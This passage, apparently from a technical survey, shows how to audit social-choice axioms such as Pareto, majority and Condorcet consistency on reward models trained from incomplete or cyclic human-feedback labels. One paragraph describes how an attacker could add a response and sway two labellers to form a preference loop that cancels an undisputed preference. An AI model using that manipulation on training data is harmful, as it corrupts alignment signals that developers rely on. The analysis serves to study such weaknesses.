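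These preferences over matchings form the same loop as in the three-voter example. Person 3 prefers B to A, person 2 prefers C to B, person 1 prefers A to C, and nobody has any other preference among the three. The loop arises because "no preference" is not transitive. Nobody distinguishes large from medium or medium from small, but everyone distinguishes large from small. If the missing preferences were ties, as in a weak order, dominance could not form a loop, because whenever everyone finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, everyone also finds A at least as good as C. The no-objection version can therefore always be satisfied if every ballot is a weak order over all the candidates, which includes truncated ballots whose unranked candidates are tied for last.

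Kavitha and colleagues also prove that, with partial-order preferences, deciding whether a Pareto-optimal matching exists is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. They prove this result by turning a known NP-complete problem, finding a small set of points in a network that touches every link, into a matching problem. Checking whether a given matching is Pareto optimal is much easier. For each agent, one looks for a matching that gives that agent something better without giving anyone else something they like less.

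The problem is hard because there are too many matchings to list. Twenty agents and twenty objects can be fully matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Someone auditing a reward model starts with a list of responses, and nine responses form only 36 pairs, so the NP-completeness result is no obstacle there.

The matching example requires only one undominated option, which is easier to find than a full ranking. Suppose everyone who has compared x with a, b or c prefers x, while a, b and c form a loop. Then no ranking meets all the requirements, but x is still undominated. A developer who needs only the best response can ignore a loop among the lower options.

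### Incomparable is weaker than indifferent

The rooms example treats a missing preference as indifference. Kavitha and colleagues mention an alternative for data that record ties and incomparability separately. Under it, a dominates b only if every voter reports that a is at least as good as b and at least one prefers a. If any voter reports the two as incomparable, a does not dominate b. Fewer options are therefore dominated, and more are Pareto-optimal.

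Suppose the three people find the medium room incomparable with the other two, perhaps because it is smaller than the large one but has a better view, and larger than the small one but noisier. Moving from A to B now gives person 1 a room they have not called at least as good as their old one, so B no longer dominates A. All six full matchings are Pareto-optimal. This definition never produces a loop when voters' preferences are transitive, for the same reason as with weak orders. It also covers more pairs than the all-voter version, because it still applies when some voters report ties. If an interface has separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare", this definition can use the ties without risking an unsatisfiable axiom.

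Heitzig objects to letting one voter's preference decide when all the others report a tie. In one example, a jury must give an award to one of two candidates, and every juror but one thinks they are equally deserving. Heitzig would rather draw lots than exclude a candidate because of one juror, since people who report a tie often want the group to treat the two alike. The objection also applies to the no-objection version, but not to the all-voter or observed versions, whose requirement doesn't apply if any voter reports a tie.

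### Heitzig's condition for profiles with loops

Heitzig keeps a Pareto condition usable by dropping it where unanimous preferences form a cycle. If everyone prefers a to b, then b is unacceptable as the group's choice, unless a chain of equally unanimous preferences leads from b back to a. One form of the condition uses unanimity among all voters, and another uses unanimity among voters who are not undecided, which corresponds to the observed version. The equivalent condition for rankings requires a to be ranked above b unless such a chain exists.

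In the three-voter loop, a chain leads from b through c back to a, so the requirement on a and b no longer applies, and neither do the other two. Heitzig gives two reasons for dropping them. If "everyone prefers a to b" were enough to exclude b, the same argument would also exclude a and c, leaving nothing to choose. Those who object to b in this way also gain little, because the same kind of objection applies to a.

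There is always a ranking that satisfies this condition. Candidates in the same loop or in overlapping loops form a group, and the requirements between groups contain no loop, so the groups can be ordered. Heitzig also constructs rules that choose winners, meet the condition and run in polynomial time. These rules use majorities of many different strengths and choose candidates for whom every chain of objections has an equally strong chain in reply.

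Under the one-label condition, an ordinary reward model satisfies the observed form of Heitzig's condition. Xiao and colleagues show that the model then ranks responses by the number of comparisons they win. Suppose a beat b and no chain leads from b back to a. Then a also beat every response that b beat, because if b beat c and c beat a, that would be a chain from b to a. So a has all of b's wins plus its win over b, and ranks higher. This makes the reward model's Pareto failures look much less serious, since they occur only inside loops.

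Heitzig's condition drops every requirement inside a loop, however strong the evidence for it. Suppose 99 more voters joined voter 1 in the three-voter loop, each stating only a ≻ b. The condition would still allow b above a, because two comparisons, each stated by one voter, are enough to cancel a requirement that 100 voters support. The requirement on a and b also depends on a third candidate, since removing c would restore it.

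Anyone who can add candidates could exploit this. Canidio describes an attacker who inserts transactions to create a loop around a pair on which the applications agree. In human feedback, an attacker could cancel an undisputed preference for a over b by adding one response c and getting one labeller to prefer b to c and another to prefer c to a. A candidate that has never lost a comparison is safe, because no chain can lead to it.

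Canidio's own remedy keeps more of the requirements. It takes each group of transactions connected by loops, moves one or more to the bottom and keeps the preferences among the rest. If it moves c in the three-voter loop, the order is a, b, c, which respects two of the three preferences. But a default order set in advance, such as one based on each transaction's fee, determines which transactions move. If a hundred voters preferred a to b, a default order that put a last would still move a below b, breaking the best-supported requirement. Heitzig's condition allows this outcome but does not require it.

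### How to run the test

1. Choose a reading of the gaps and a version of the axiom. If the reading allows it, add the comparisons that follow by transitivity within each ballot.
2. For every pair, count the voters who prefer each candidate, those who report a tie and those who have not compared them. Draw an arrow from a to b if the chosen version requires a above b.
3. Repeatedly remove a candidate with no arrow pointing to it from the remaining candidates. If this removes everyone, the order of removal is a ranking that satisfies the axiom. If it stops early, there is a loop among the candidates left.
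4. Compare the rule's ranking with every arrow. Count violations inside loops separately from the others.

An example of the observed version has five responses, p, q, r, s and t. The recorded results are p over q 2–0, q over r 1–0, r over s 1–0, s over q 1–0, s over t 3–0 and a 1–1 split between p and t, with no labels on the other pairs. This gives five arrows, because the split pair has none. Step 3 removes p and then stops, because each of the other four has an arrow pointing to it. Response t has no arrow leading out, so it cannot be part of a loop, which leaves the loop of q, r and s. On larger datasets, it is more reliable to use a standard routine for finding strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which a chain of arrows leads from every member to every other.

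No ranking can satisfy the observed version on this profile. Heitzig's condition drops the three requirements in the loop but still requires p to rank above q and s above t. If a reward model returns p, q, t, r, s, it breaks the requirement on s and t, which three labels support and which is outside the loop. The audit should then report that it used the observed version, that three of the five requirements lie in a loop, and that the model broke one of the other two. It should also give the number of labels behind each requirement, because the arrow is the same whether one label or a hundred support it.

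## Test majority consistency

A table of pairwise totals is enough to test Pareto optimality, but not majority consistency, which depends on what each voter ranks first. Consider two electorates of three voters, all with complete rankings:

- Electorate 1: two voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c and one ranks c ≻ b ≻ a
- Electorate 2: one voter ranks a ≻ b ≻ c, one c ≻ a ≻ b and one b ≻ a ≻ c

In both electorates, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by 2–1. But two voters rank a first in electorate 1 and only one does in electorate 2, so only electorate 1 has a majority winner. An auditor therefore needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, which makes the test impossible without labeller identifiers, however many labels the dataset holds.

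### Ballots without a first choice

In an incomplete profile, a voter may have no identifiable first choice, for example because several candidates are unbeaten, meaning that the voter ranks nothing above them. Endriss and Fioravanti imagine an app user who prefers Instagram to Facebook, Facebook to TikTok, and Gmail to Yahoo, but has not compared Uber with anything. Instagram, Gmail and Uber are all unbeaten, so any of the three could be the user's favourite.

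A voter may also never have seen some of the candidates, which is common in human feedback. A labeller who has compared four of nine responses can have a clear favourite among the four, but might have liked one of the other five better. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) says that the majority axiom has "no clear translation" to preference models, but for a different reason, which is that these models score every response instead of choosing a winner.

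Cyclic labels cause the same problem. If a labeller prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each response loses to another, so none is first. This matters only when the cycle is at the top, because if the labeller also prefers d to all three, d is the first choice.

### Truncated ballots keep the axiom meaningful

The claim that majority consistency is undefined on incomplete profiles is too broad, because many incomplete ballots still have a first choice. Suppose a voter lists only red, meaning to place green and blue below it. Red is the voter's first choice, even though the voter has not ranked green against blue. If three out of five voters do this, red is the majority winner and the axiom applies.

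Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, reads short ballots in this way, but also lets voters rank candidates equally. A voter who ranks two candidates joint first has no single first choice, even if the ballot covers every candidate.

A result about repeated elections also shows that first choices depend little on the rest of the ballot. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), the guarantees of a rule based on first choices extend to truncated ballots, provided each voter lists at least one candidate. Checking some of the paper's fairness conditions that involve every rank is much harder. Even when each ballot omits only two candidates, it can become coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in general.

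### Three definitions of a first choice

When gaps remain at the top of a ballot, an auditor can define a voter's first choice in at least three ways:

- *Strict*: the voter ranks it above every other candidate.
- *Unbeaten*: the voter ranks nothing above it.
- *Best seen*: the voter ranks it above every other candidate that they have compared with anything.

If a ballot is a partial order, a candidate is the strict first choice exactly when it is the only unbeaten one. This equivalence depends on including the comparisons that follow by transitivity. If a voter has stated only a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a is the only unbeaten candidate, but the voter has not explicitly ranked a above c.

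The strict and unbeaten definitions are especially useful when comparisons are missing because nobody asked voters for them. A strict first choice is first in every completion of the ballot, and an unbeaten candidate is first in at least one. The two counts therefore give the smallest and largest number of first places a candidate could have. In the colour profile with two short ballots, two voters have stated only blue ≻ red. Blue therefore has between one and three first places, red has exactly two, and green has between zero and two. Blue has a majority only if both of those voters also prefer it to green.

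The unbeaten definition does not work as a test by itself, because several candidates can pass the threshold at once. If two voters state only a ≻ c and have never seen b, then a and b are both unbeaten on both ballots, but they cannot both come first. A response that nobody has labelled is also unbeaten on every ballot.

### What plurality rules commit one to

Ordinary plurality voting gives one point to each voter's favourite. Endriss and Fioravanti study ways to extend it to partial orders, all of which reduce to the ordinary rule when every ballot is complete. Three possible rules score the app user's ballot as follows:

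| Rule for unbeaten candidates | Instagram | Gmail | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| one point each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one point split equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| one point for each candidate it beats | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Facebook, TikTok and Yahoo get nothing in any row. If this user were the only voter, Instagram would win alone under the last rule but tie with Gmail and Uber under the other two. The tie satisfies what Endriss and Fioravanti call Faithfulness, which requires that the winners with a single voter be exactly the unbeaten candidates.

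They also consider a voter who narrows their set of unbeaten candidates, for instance by deciding that Gmail is better than Uber. Their Contraction axiom requires any winner that stays in this voter's unbeaten set to keep winning. They prove that if a rule satisfies Contraction, Faithfulness and some standard conditions, it must give all the unbeaten candidates on a ballot the same score, and never raise that score when there are more of them. Both the one-point and split-point rules meet these requirements.

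Strong Contraction requires that narrowing the set can harm only the candidates the voter removed from it. Only the one-point rule meets this requirement along with the standard conditions. The split-point rule fails because removing Uber raises Instagram and Gmail from a third of a point to half a point each, which could stop some other candidate from winning. To satisfy Strong Contraction, the rule must ignore everything except which candidates are unbeaten. If no user had compared Uber with anything, Uber would get a point from everyone and could not lose. That might be acceptable for users who considered Uber and declined to compare it, which is how Endriss and Fioravanti interpret a gap, but not for labellers who never saw a response.

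Contraction also protects majority winners under the strict definition. Without it, a rule could give one point to a sole unbeaten candidate but three points each when there are two. If three voters had a as their only unbeaten candidate and two had both b and c, then b and c would each get six points and a only three. Under contraction, sharing the top cannot raise a candidate's score, so a always gets more points from the three voters than b or c gets from the two.

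### Which voters to count

"More than half" can mean more than half of all voters or more than half of those with a first choice. A similar question arises in American ranked-choice elections, where officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes in each round and transfer that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate listed. A ballot with no remaining candidates drops out of the count, so the winner may have a majority in the final round but not of all votes cast. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found such winners in 57 of 72 elections that did not let voters rank every candidate, and in 38 of 110 that did. These results do not violate majority consistency, which concerns first choices rather than final-round totals, but whether each of these winners had a majority depends on whether the dropped ballots are included in the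 total.

In the colour profile with two short ballots, red is the strict first choice of two voters and blue of one. Neither has a majority of all five voters, but red has a majority of the three who have a strict first choice. Counting only those three would therefore require red to come first, even though blue was the majority winner when all five ballots were complete.

The smaller denominator can also contradict Condorcet consistency. Suppose one voter ranks a ≻ b ≻ c and two voters state only b ≻ a. Only the first voter has a strict first choice, so a has a majority of one out of one. But b beats a 2–1 and c 1–0, so b is the Condorcet winner by observed majorities.

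### Why the strict definition is safe

Counting strict first choices over all voters avoids the conflict, because Condorcet consistency then implies majority consistency, as it does on complete profiles. If more than half of all voters rank a above every other candidate, then fewer than half can rank any given candidate x above a. So a beats every other candidate and is the Condorcet winner.

The proof requires only that nobody has stated both a ≻ x and x ≻ a, so ballots can be incomplete or intransitive. A labeller who saw the same pair twice could violate this condition. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) uses the implication for ordinary rankings to show in one step that the Schulze method satisfies the majority criterion.

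An auditor can also leave out voters who compared none of the candidates, such as labellers who never saw the prompt. These voters cannot have stated x ≻ a, so the proof still works. The conflict above came from leaving out voters who compared some candidates but have no first choice.

The strict definition ignores a lot of information from partial ballots, and splitting points recovers some of it. Let each voter divide one point equally among their unbeaten candidates, and call a the majority winner if it gets more than half of all the points. If the ballots are partial orders, a is still the Condorcet winner. For any other candidate x:

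- a voter who states a ≻ x gives a at most one point
- a voter who states x ≻ a gives a nothing
- a voter who leaves the pair unranked gives a at most half a point, because at least one other candidate must also be unbeaten on that ballot

These points can add up to more than half the total only if more voters state a ≻ x than x ≻ a. For example, if one voter ranks a ≻ b ≻ c and another states only a ≻ c, then a gets 1.5 points out of 2 and must come first. Under the strict definition, a has one first place out of two, which is not a majority.

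### A conflict between two axioms

The best-seen definition can make majority consistency and Condorcet consistency impossible to satisfy together. Suppose three voters saw only a and c and prefer a, and two voters rank b ≻ a ≻ c. Counting all five voters, the definitions give these results:

| First choice | a | b | Who must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | 0 | 2 | no requirement |
| unbeaten | 3 | 5 | both a and b, which is impossible |
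| unbeaten, one point split equally | 1.5 | 3.5 | b |
| best seen | 3 | 2 | a |

In the observed majorities, b beats a 2–0, b beats c 2–0 and a beats c 5–0. Condorcet consistency therefore requires b to come first, while majority consistency with the best-seen definition requires a to come first, so no rule can satisfy both. The best-seen definition also conflicts with the observed version of Pareto optimality, since everyone who compared a and b prefers b.

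If the gaps exist because nobody asked those voters about b, either candidate could be the true majority winner. Candidate a has a majority only if all three voters who have not seen b prefer a to b, whereas b needs only one of them to rank it first. The best-seen definition assumes that all three prefer a. In human feedback, this would penalise a response added late in data collection, because many labellers would have chosen their favourites before it appeared.

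### The claim about reward models

Xiao and colleagues argue that the reward model fails majority consistency under the one-label condition because cyclic preferences can leave a labeller with no top-ranked response. But consistent labellers who have compared only a few pairs may also have no top-ranked response. The strict definition also remains usable in both cases, since an auditor can always check whether a labeller has preferred one response to all the others.

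On that definition, their claim is wrong. A labeller whose strict first choice is a must have supplied every label that involves a. No other labeller can then have a strict first choice, because they would need to have compared it with every other response, and the first labeller would already have labelled at least one of those pairs. With two or more labellers, no response can therefore have a majority of first choices, so every rule satisfies the axiom. With only one labeller, a majority winner beats every other response, so the reward model ranks it first by Xiao and colleagues' theorem on Condorcet consistency.

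Their claim is correct on the best-seen definition. Suppose three labellers compare four responses:

- labeller 1 states only a ≻ b
- labeller 2 states only a ≻ c
- labeller 3 states d ≻ a, d ≻ b, d ≻ c and b ≻ c

Each of the six pairs has exactly one label, and nobody's preferences are cyclic. Two of the three labellers prefer *a* to every other response they saw, but the reward model ranks *d* first because *d* wins all three of its comparisons. This is a weak objection to the reward model, because any rule that ranked *a* first would violate Condorcet consistency. Xiao and colleagues later prove that a modified loss satisfies majority consistency, but only for complete profiles, where each labeller's first choice is well defined.

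### What to report

If the gaps exist because nobody asked, an auditor can use the smallest and largest possible numbers of first places to reach one of three verdicts:

- *The axiom applies.* Some candidate's smallest count is more than half the voters, so the rule must rank that candidate first.
- *There is no majority winner.* No candidate's largest count is more than half, so every rule satisfies the axiom.
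- *Undetermined.* Some candidate could have a majority, but none certainly does.

If voters considered the candidates and could not compare them, they have no hidden first choice, so the auditor can use the strict count alone and the test is never undetermined. A voter with a cycle at the top of their preferences has no completion, so the auditor should include that voter in the denominator but not count a first place for any candidate.

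The report should state how it interprets missing preferences, how it defines a first choice, what denominator it uses, and how many voters have no first choice and why. If the data have no labeller identifiers, it should call the axiom untested. For the colour profile with two short ballots, if nobody asked those two voters about green, the verdict is "undetermined: blue has one to three first places out of five". Asking both voters to compare blue with green would resolve the verdict.

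## Test pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency

On incomplete data, Pareto optimality can be impossible to satisfy, and testing majority consistency requires labeller identifiers. Pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency avoid both problems. They depend only on how many voters prefer each candidate in each pair, and they apply only when the pairwise majorities produce a ranking or a winner, respectively.

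### Pair totals are enough

To test either axiom, an auditor needs only the number of votes for each candidate in every pair. These votes can come from people who have each compared only two candidates. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the alignment methods in their survey also take only pairwise vote shares as input, which makes them C2 rules in social choice theory.

First choices are harder to collect. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) studies which voting rules one can compute by asking voters about only some of the candidates at a time. Plurality cannot be computed this way, however many questions one asks. Questions about pairs are not enough because electorates with identical pair totals can have different numbers of first choices, as the two three-voter electorates show.

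Both axioms are also conditional. If a majority cycle includes every candidate, there is no pairwise majority ranking or Condorcet winner, so neither axiom requires anything. The observed version of Pareto optimality has no such condition, which is why the three-voter loop makes it impossible to satisfy. There is always a ranking that satisfies both majority axioms. It is the pairwise majority ranking if one exists, any ranking with the Condorcet winner on top if only a Condorcet winner exists, and any ranking if neither exists.

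The axioms may require little when there are many candidates. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that even with three labellers, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The result must assume substantial disagreement, since three labellers with the same ranking never produce a cycle. Condorcet consistency also still applies if there is a Condorcet winner and the cycle is among the other candidates.

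### The price is coverage

If nobody has compared a and b, neither has a majority over the other. Every ranking puts one of them above the other, so no ranking matches a majority on every pair, and pairwise majority consistency requires nothing, even if voters agree unanimously about every other pair. Condorcet consistency applies whenever one candidate has a majority over each of the others. With m candidates, this involves only m − 1 pairs instead of all m(m − 1)/2. For nine candidates, that is 8 pairs instead of 36.

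Nearly complete coverage is often not enough. Suppose there are nine candidates, and each of the 36 pairs has a 95 per cent chance of being covered, independently of the others. The chance that all 36 pairs are covered is then only 16 per cent, while the chance that all eight contests of a given candidate are covered is 66 per cent.

A tie has the same effect as an uncovered pair. An odd number of voters rules out ties on a complete profile, but on an incomplete profile the number of voters who compared each pair must be odd, whatever the size of the electorate. With two labels per pair, any disagreement produces a tie. If two labellers had a three-quarters chance of agreeing on each pair, independently of the other pairs, the chance of no ties among 36 pairs would be about 1 in 31,000. Using one or three labels per pair would avoid ties.

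Eight contests are also enough only if they are the right eight, and the auditor may not know in advance which candidate will win. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) measures how many extra questions this uncertainty can require. In its model, each question reveals a voter's next favourite candidate. A method is judged by the worst-case ratio between the number of questions it asks and the smallest number that would have revealed the winner in hindsight. For plurality voting, the best achievable ratio is 2. For the Borda rule, the paper gives a method whose ratio grows at most with the square root of the number of candidates. For every rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of candidates, roughly as it would if the method collected every ranking in full.

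If there are no ties, showing that none of nine candidates is a Condorcet winner takes at least nine pairwise contests, because every candidate must lose at least once and each contest has only one loser. An auditor should distinguish a profile where this has been shown from one where some candidate has won all its contests so far but has not faced everyone. Condorcet consistency does not constrain the outcome in either case, but in the second, more labels could reveal a Condorcet winner that the rule would have to elect.

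Human feedback often lacks the necessary coverage. As Dai and Fleisig point out, each evaluator sees only a small subset of the alternatives, and only a small subset of evaluators sees each alternative. The one-label condition also requires full coverage, so it fails if a developer collects 20 labels on 20 of the 36 pairs. Pairwise majority consistency then imposes no constraint, and the theorem by Xiao and colleagues doesn't apply.

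### A version for partly covered profiles

A developer could remove every violation of pairwise majority consistency by deleting all the labels on one pair, because the axiom would then require nothing. Suppose that w beats x, y and z by 3–0 each, x beats y 3–0, x beats z 2–1, and nobody has compared y with z. Pairwise majority consistency allows all 24 rankings, including z, y, x, w, which contradicts every majority. Condorcet consistency requires w to come first, but still allows w, z, y, x.

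The *acyclic version* is a better test for such data. It requires the result to agree with all the observed majorities if they contain no cycle. In the example, only two rankings pass: w, x, y, z and w, x, z, y. Nasipuri and colleagues' formal definition of pairwise majority consistency works in much the same way, since it covers only pairs with a strict majority. They assume complete rankings, where only a tie can leave a pair without a majority, but the idea also applies to missing comparisons.

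The acyclic version doesn't need a majority on every pair, so its condition is weaker than the original's and the axiom is stronger. It requires the same result as the original on every profile where a pairwise majority ranking exists, and it adds requirements on others. It can still always be satisfied, because the removal procedure from the Pareto test produces a suitable ranking whenever the majorities contain no cycle.

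The weakness of the acyclic version is that a single majority cycle removes all its requirements. If three more responses formed a cycle at the bottom of the example, it would no longer require w to rank above anything. An auditor can keep the requirements outside cycles by adapting Heitzig's Pareto condition to majorities, so that if a beats b, the result must rank a above b unless a chain of majorities leads from b back to a. This condition also implies Condorcet consistency, because no chain can lead to a candidate that has never lost.

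Nasipuri and colleagues' second method keeps still more of the majorities. It drops only enough to break every cycle, and never drops a unanimous one. Breaking every cycle this way is possible with complete rankings, but not always with observed majorities. In the three-voter loop, every majority is unanimous, so breaking the loop means dropping a unanimous one.

### A majority of whom?

Xiao and colleagues use observed majorities, which count only the voters who compared the pair. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) instead requires an absolute majority, more than half of all voters, even though its model includes only some of each voter's comparisons. The difference may matter little in the paper's intended application, where the voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a developer with a few principles can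 apply each of them to every pair.

With human labellers, the two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a developer has 40 labellers and collects three labels per pair. A 3–0 result is an observed majority, but an absolute majority needs 21 votes. Under the one-label condition with two or more labellers, no pair has an absolute majority, so every rule trivially satisfies both axioms. The positive result by Xiao and colleagues is therefore informative about reward models only if "majority" means observed majority.

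Every absolute majority is also an observed majority, since if more than half of all voters prefer a, fewer than half can prefer b. If nobody reports a tie, an observed majority is absolute exactly when its lead is larger than the number of voters who haven't compared the pair. For example, a 30–20 majority is absolute if nine other voters haven't compared the pair, but not if ten haven't.

The definitions can give different results when some voters are indifferent, even if every voter has compared the pair. If 40 voters prefer a, 30 prefer b and 30 are indifferent, a has more support than b but not an absolute majority. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang) notes that the usual definition of a Condorcet winner in this case compares the number of voters who prefer each candidate, so a beats b.

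A less obvious problem with observed majorities is that each pair may have a different electorate. Suppose 60 labellers rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 40 rank b ≻ c ≻ a. If everyone compares every pair, a beats both rivals 60–40 and is the Condorcet winner. Now suppose only the group of 40 compares a with b, while everyone still compares the other two pairs. Then b beats a 40–0 and c 100–0, so b is the Condorcet winner by observed majorities, although 60 per cent of the labellers rank a first. Repeating the same questions to the same people would give the same result, so this isn't sampling error.

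Counting only absolute majorities ignores a lot of data, but missing voters cannot overturn those majorities. In the colour profile with two short ballots, the observed majorities form a cycle, so the acyclic version requires nothing. Only two of them, blue over red and red over green, are absolute majorities, supported by more than half of all five voters. If the auditor counts only these two, there is no cycle, and the acyclic version requires the ranking blue, red, green. This was also the pairwise majority ranking when all five ballots were complete.

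### Condorcet winners over completions

If preferences are missing because nobody asked the voters for them, an auditor can consider every completion of the profile. Konczak and Lang call a candidate a *necessary Condorcet winner* if it is the Condorcet winner in every completion, and a *possible Condorcet winner* if it is the Condorcet winner in at least one.

There are usually far too many completions to list, but pair totals give the answer. For n voters whose ballots are partial orders:

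- a is a necessary Condorcet winner exactly when, for every other candidate b, more than n/2 voters state a ≻ b
- a is a possible Condorcet winner exactly when, for every other candidate b, fewer than n/2 voters state b ≻ a

To see why, let A be the number of voters who state a ≻ b and B the number who state b ≻ a. If all the remaining voters turn out to prefer b, a gets only A votes. If they all turn out to prefer a, it gets n − B. The smallest and largest possible leads of a over b are therefore

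$$N^{\min}(a,b) = A - (n - A) = 2A - n, \qquad N^{\max}(a,b) = (n - B) - B = n - 2B.$$

The smallest lead is positive when A is more than n/2, and the largest lead is positive when B is less than n/2.

For a to be a possible Condorcet winner, it must also be able to beat all its rivals in the same completion. Konczak and Lang construct a completion that gives a its best possible result against every rival at once. On each ballot, they put the candidates that the voter ranks above a at the top, then a, then everyone else. This never contradicts the ballot, because if the voter ranks x above y and y above a, transitivity also puts x above a, so x is already in the top group. Each voter then prefers a to every rival except those the ballot already ranks above it.

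These tests differ from observed majorities in a five-voter profile where three voters state only a ≻ c and two rank b ≻ a ≻ c. Here, n/2 is 2.5.

| Candidate | Fewest votes for it against any rival | Most votes for any rival against it | Possible winner | Necessary winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, against b | 2, for b | yes | no |
| b | 2, against a and c | 0 | yes | no |
| c | 0, against a and b | 5, for a | no | no |

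Candidate b is the Condorcet winner by observed majorities, so a rule that puts a first violates the axiom. If the test uses completions instead, the auditor cannot tell whether the rule violates it, because a and b are both possible winners and neither is a necessary winner. Each of the three short ballots has three completions, so the profile has 27. Candidate a wins in the eight where all three voters put a above b, and b wins in the other 19. The data do not show that the completions are equally likely, so 19/27 cannot be taken as the probability that b wins. Asking the three voters to compare a with b would settle the question, and a single answer in favour of b would make b the necessary winner.

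A necessary Condorcet winner is always a Condorcet winner by observed majorities, and a Condorcet winner by observed majorities is always a possible one. Neither converse holds. In the colour profile with two short ballots, blue is the only possible Condorcet winner, because three of the five voters rank blue above red and three rank red above green. But blue loses to green 2–1 among the three voters who ranked both, so it is not a Condorcet winner by observed majorities. Blue is the Condorcet winner in four of the nine completions, and the other five contain a majority cycle.

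Lang lists the completions of a three-voter example in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*. The first voter says only that a is the best of the three candidates, the second says only that b ≻ a, and the third ranks c ≻ a ≻ b. Candidate c is the Condorcet winner in three of the six completions, a is the winner in two, and the remaining completion has no Condorcet winner. The pairwise totals give the same possible winners without the list. They exclude b, because two of the three voters rank a above it, but not a or c. If the second voter adds a ≻ c, a becomes a necessary Condorcet winner.

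Before counting, the auditor must add the comparisons implied by transitivity within each ballot. Suppose one voter states b ≻ c and c ≻ a, another states b ≻ d and d ≻ a, and a third has compared nothing. In the raw data, no candidate has more than one vote against a, so a looks like a possible winner. But the first two voters both imply b ≻ a, so a loses to b in every completion. The auditor needs labeller identifiers to add these comparisons, but not to compute observed majorities. The auditor must also exclude any ballot that contains a cycle, or resolve the cycle first.

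Reported ties also change the test. A voter who says that a and b are equally good supports neither, but their view is not missing. Let U be the number of voters whose view of the pair is still unknown. Then a is a necessary winner if A − B is greater than U for every rival b, and a possible winner if B − A is less than U for every rival b. Without ties, these conditions are the same as the n/2 tests.

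The completion tests are useful for a small panel whose members have compared most of the candidates, but they are not very informative when feedback is sparse. With 40 labellers and three labels per pair, no response has more than three direct votes against it in any pairing, far below the threshold of 20. Unless transitivity adds many more, every response is a possible Condorcet winner. Lang notes that when voters rank only the candidates they know, almost all candidates are typically possible winners. One alternative is to count the completions in which each candidate wins, but the result depends on how likely one assumes each completion to be.

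### Whole rankings are harder

The test for necessary winners extends to whole rankings. A ranking is the pairwise majority ranking in every completion exactly when more than n/2 voters state each of its pairwise preferences. The test for possible winners does not extend in the same way. Consider three voters and the ranking a, b, c:

- voter 1 states only c ≻ a
- voter 2 ranks b ≻ a ≻ c
- voter 3 ranks a ≻ c ≻ b

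Only one voter out of three contradicts the ranking on each pair, so each majority is possible separately. But voters 2 and 3 disagree about a and b and about b and c. For the majorities to match the ranking, voter 1 would need to prefer a to b and b to c, which contradicts c ≻ a. No completion therefore has a, b, c as its pairwise majority ranking.

The same difficulty affects many voting rules. Konczak and Lang warn that upper and lower bounds on scores are not enough to find the possible and necessary winners under rules such as Copeland, because there may be no single completion that gives one candidate its lowest score and another its highest. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014) analyses how hard these problems are for a range of rules, including Borda and Copeland. According to Lang's survey, they are often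 hard. Xia and Conitzer also distinguish a candidate that wins alone from one that ties for first place. This distinction is unnecessary for Condorcet winners, because two candidates cannot both beat each other.

### Axioms for preference models

All these tests use a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model also scores responses that nobody has compared, and the Condorcet winner among nine responses might lose to a tenth. Dai and Fleisig therefore reformulate three axioms for models that score any prompt and response. They represent each prompt–response pair as a feature vector x and each voter i as a weight vector θᵢ, so the voter's reward for x is the weighted sum of its features, ⟨θᵢ, x⟩. The voters come from a larger population, and ε is the smallest difference in reward that matters.

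- *Unanimity*: if every voter in the population prefers a to b by more than ε, the model scores a more than ε above b.
- *Condorcet consistency*: if voters prefer a to b by more than ε on average, the model scores a more than ε above b.
- *Consistency*: if the model scores a more than ε above b when fitted to any sufficiently large group of voters, it also does so when fitted to the whole population.

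These definitions need no coverage condition, because the weights give every voter a preference on every pair. But this version of Condorcet consistency differs from the usual axiom because it uses an average difference in reward, although Dai and Fleisig describe it as capturing the idea of majority preference. Suppose three voters prefer b to a by 1 point and two prefer a to b by 4 points. Candidate b wins the vote 3–2, but the average difference is 1 point in favour of a. With ε = 0, the reformulated axiom requires a to score higher, while the usual axiom requires b to come first if these are the only candidates.

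The reformulated axiom also applies to every pair with a large enough average difference, whether or not any response beats all others. It can always be satisfied, because average rewards cannot form a cycle and a model that scores each response by its average reward meets it. This makes it closer to a principle of maximising total welfare than to majority rule.

Pairwise labels cannot show whether a model reflects voters' average rewards, even if every voter compares every pair. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce the same vote shares but have different average rewards, unless the probability of choosing a response is a linear function of the reward difference. The problem therefore applies to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic function. An auditor would need to measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Halpern and colleagues mention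 the time a labeller takes to answer as a possible source of this information.

Read literally, consistency is trivial, because the whole population counts as a sufficiently large group and the condition therefore already includes the conclusion. Excluding the whole population makes the axiom non-trivial. A developer could then test it approximately by fitting separate reward models to large groups of labellers and checking whether the preferences those models share also appear in the model fitted to everyone.

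Hollender and Kraiczy extend pairwise majority consistency to unseen comparisons. In their model, each voter's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. If more than half the voters favour a direction, the reward model must also score responses higher in that direction. A rule satisfies the axiom if it returns a reward model that meets this condition whenever some linear reward model can.

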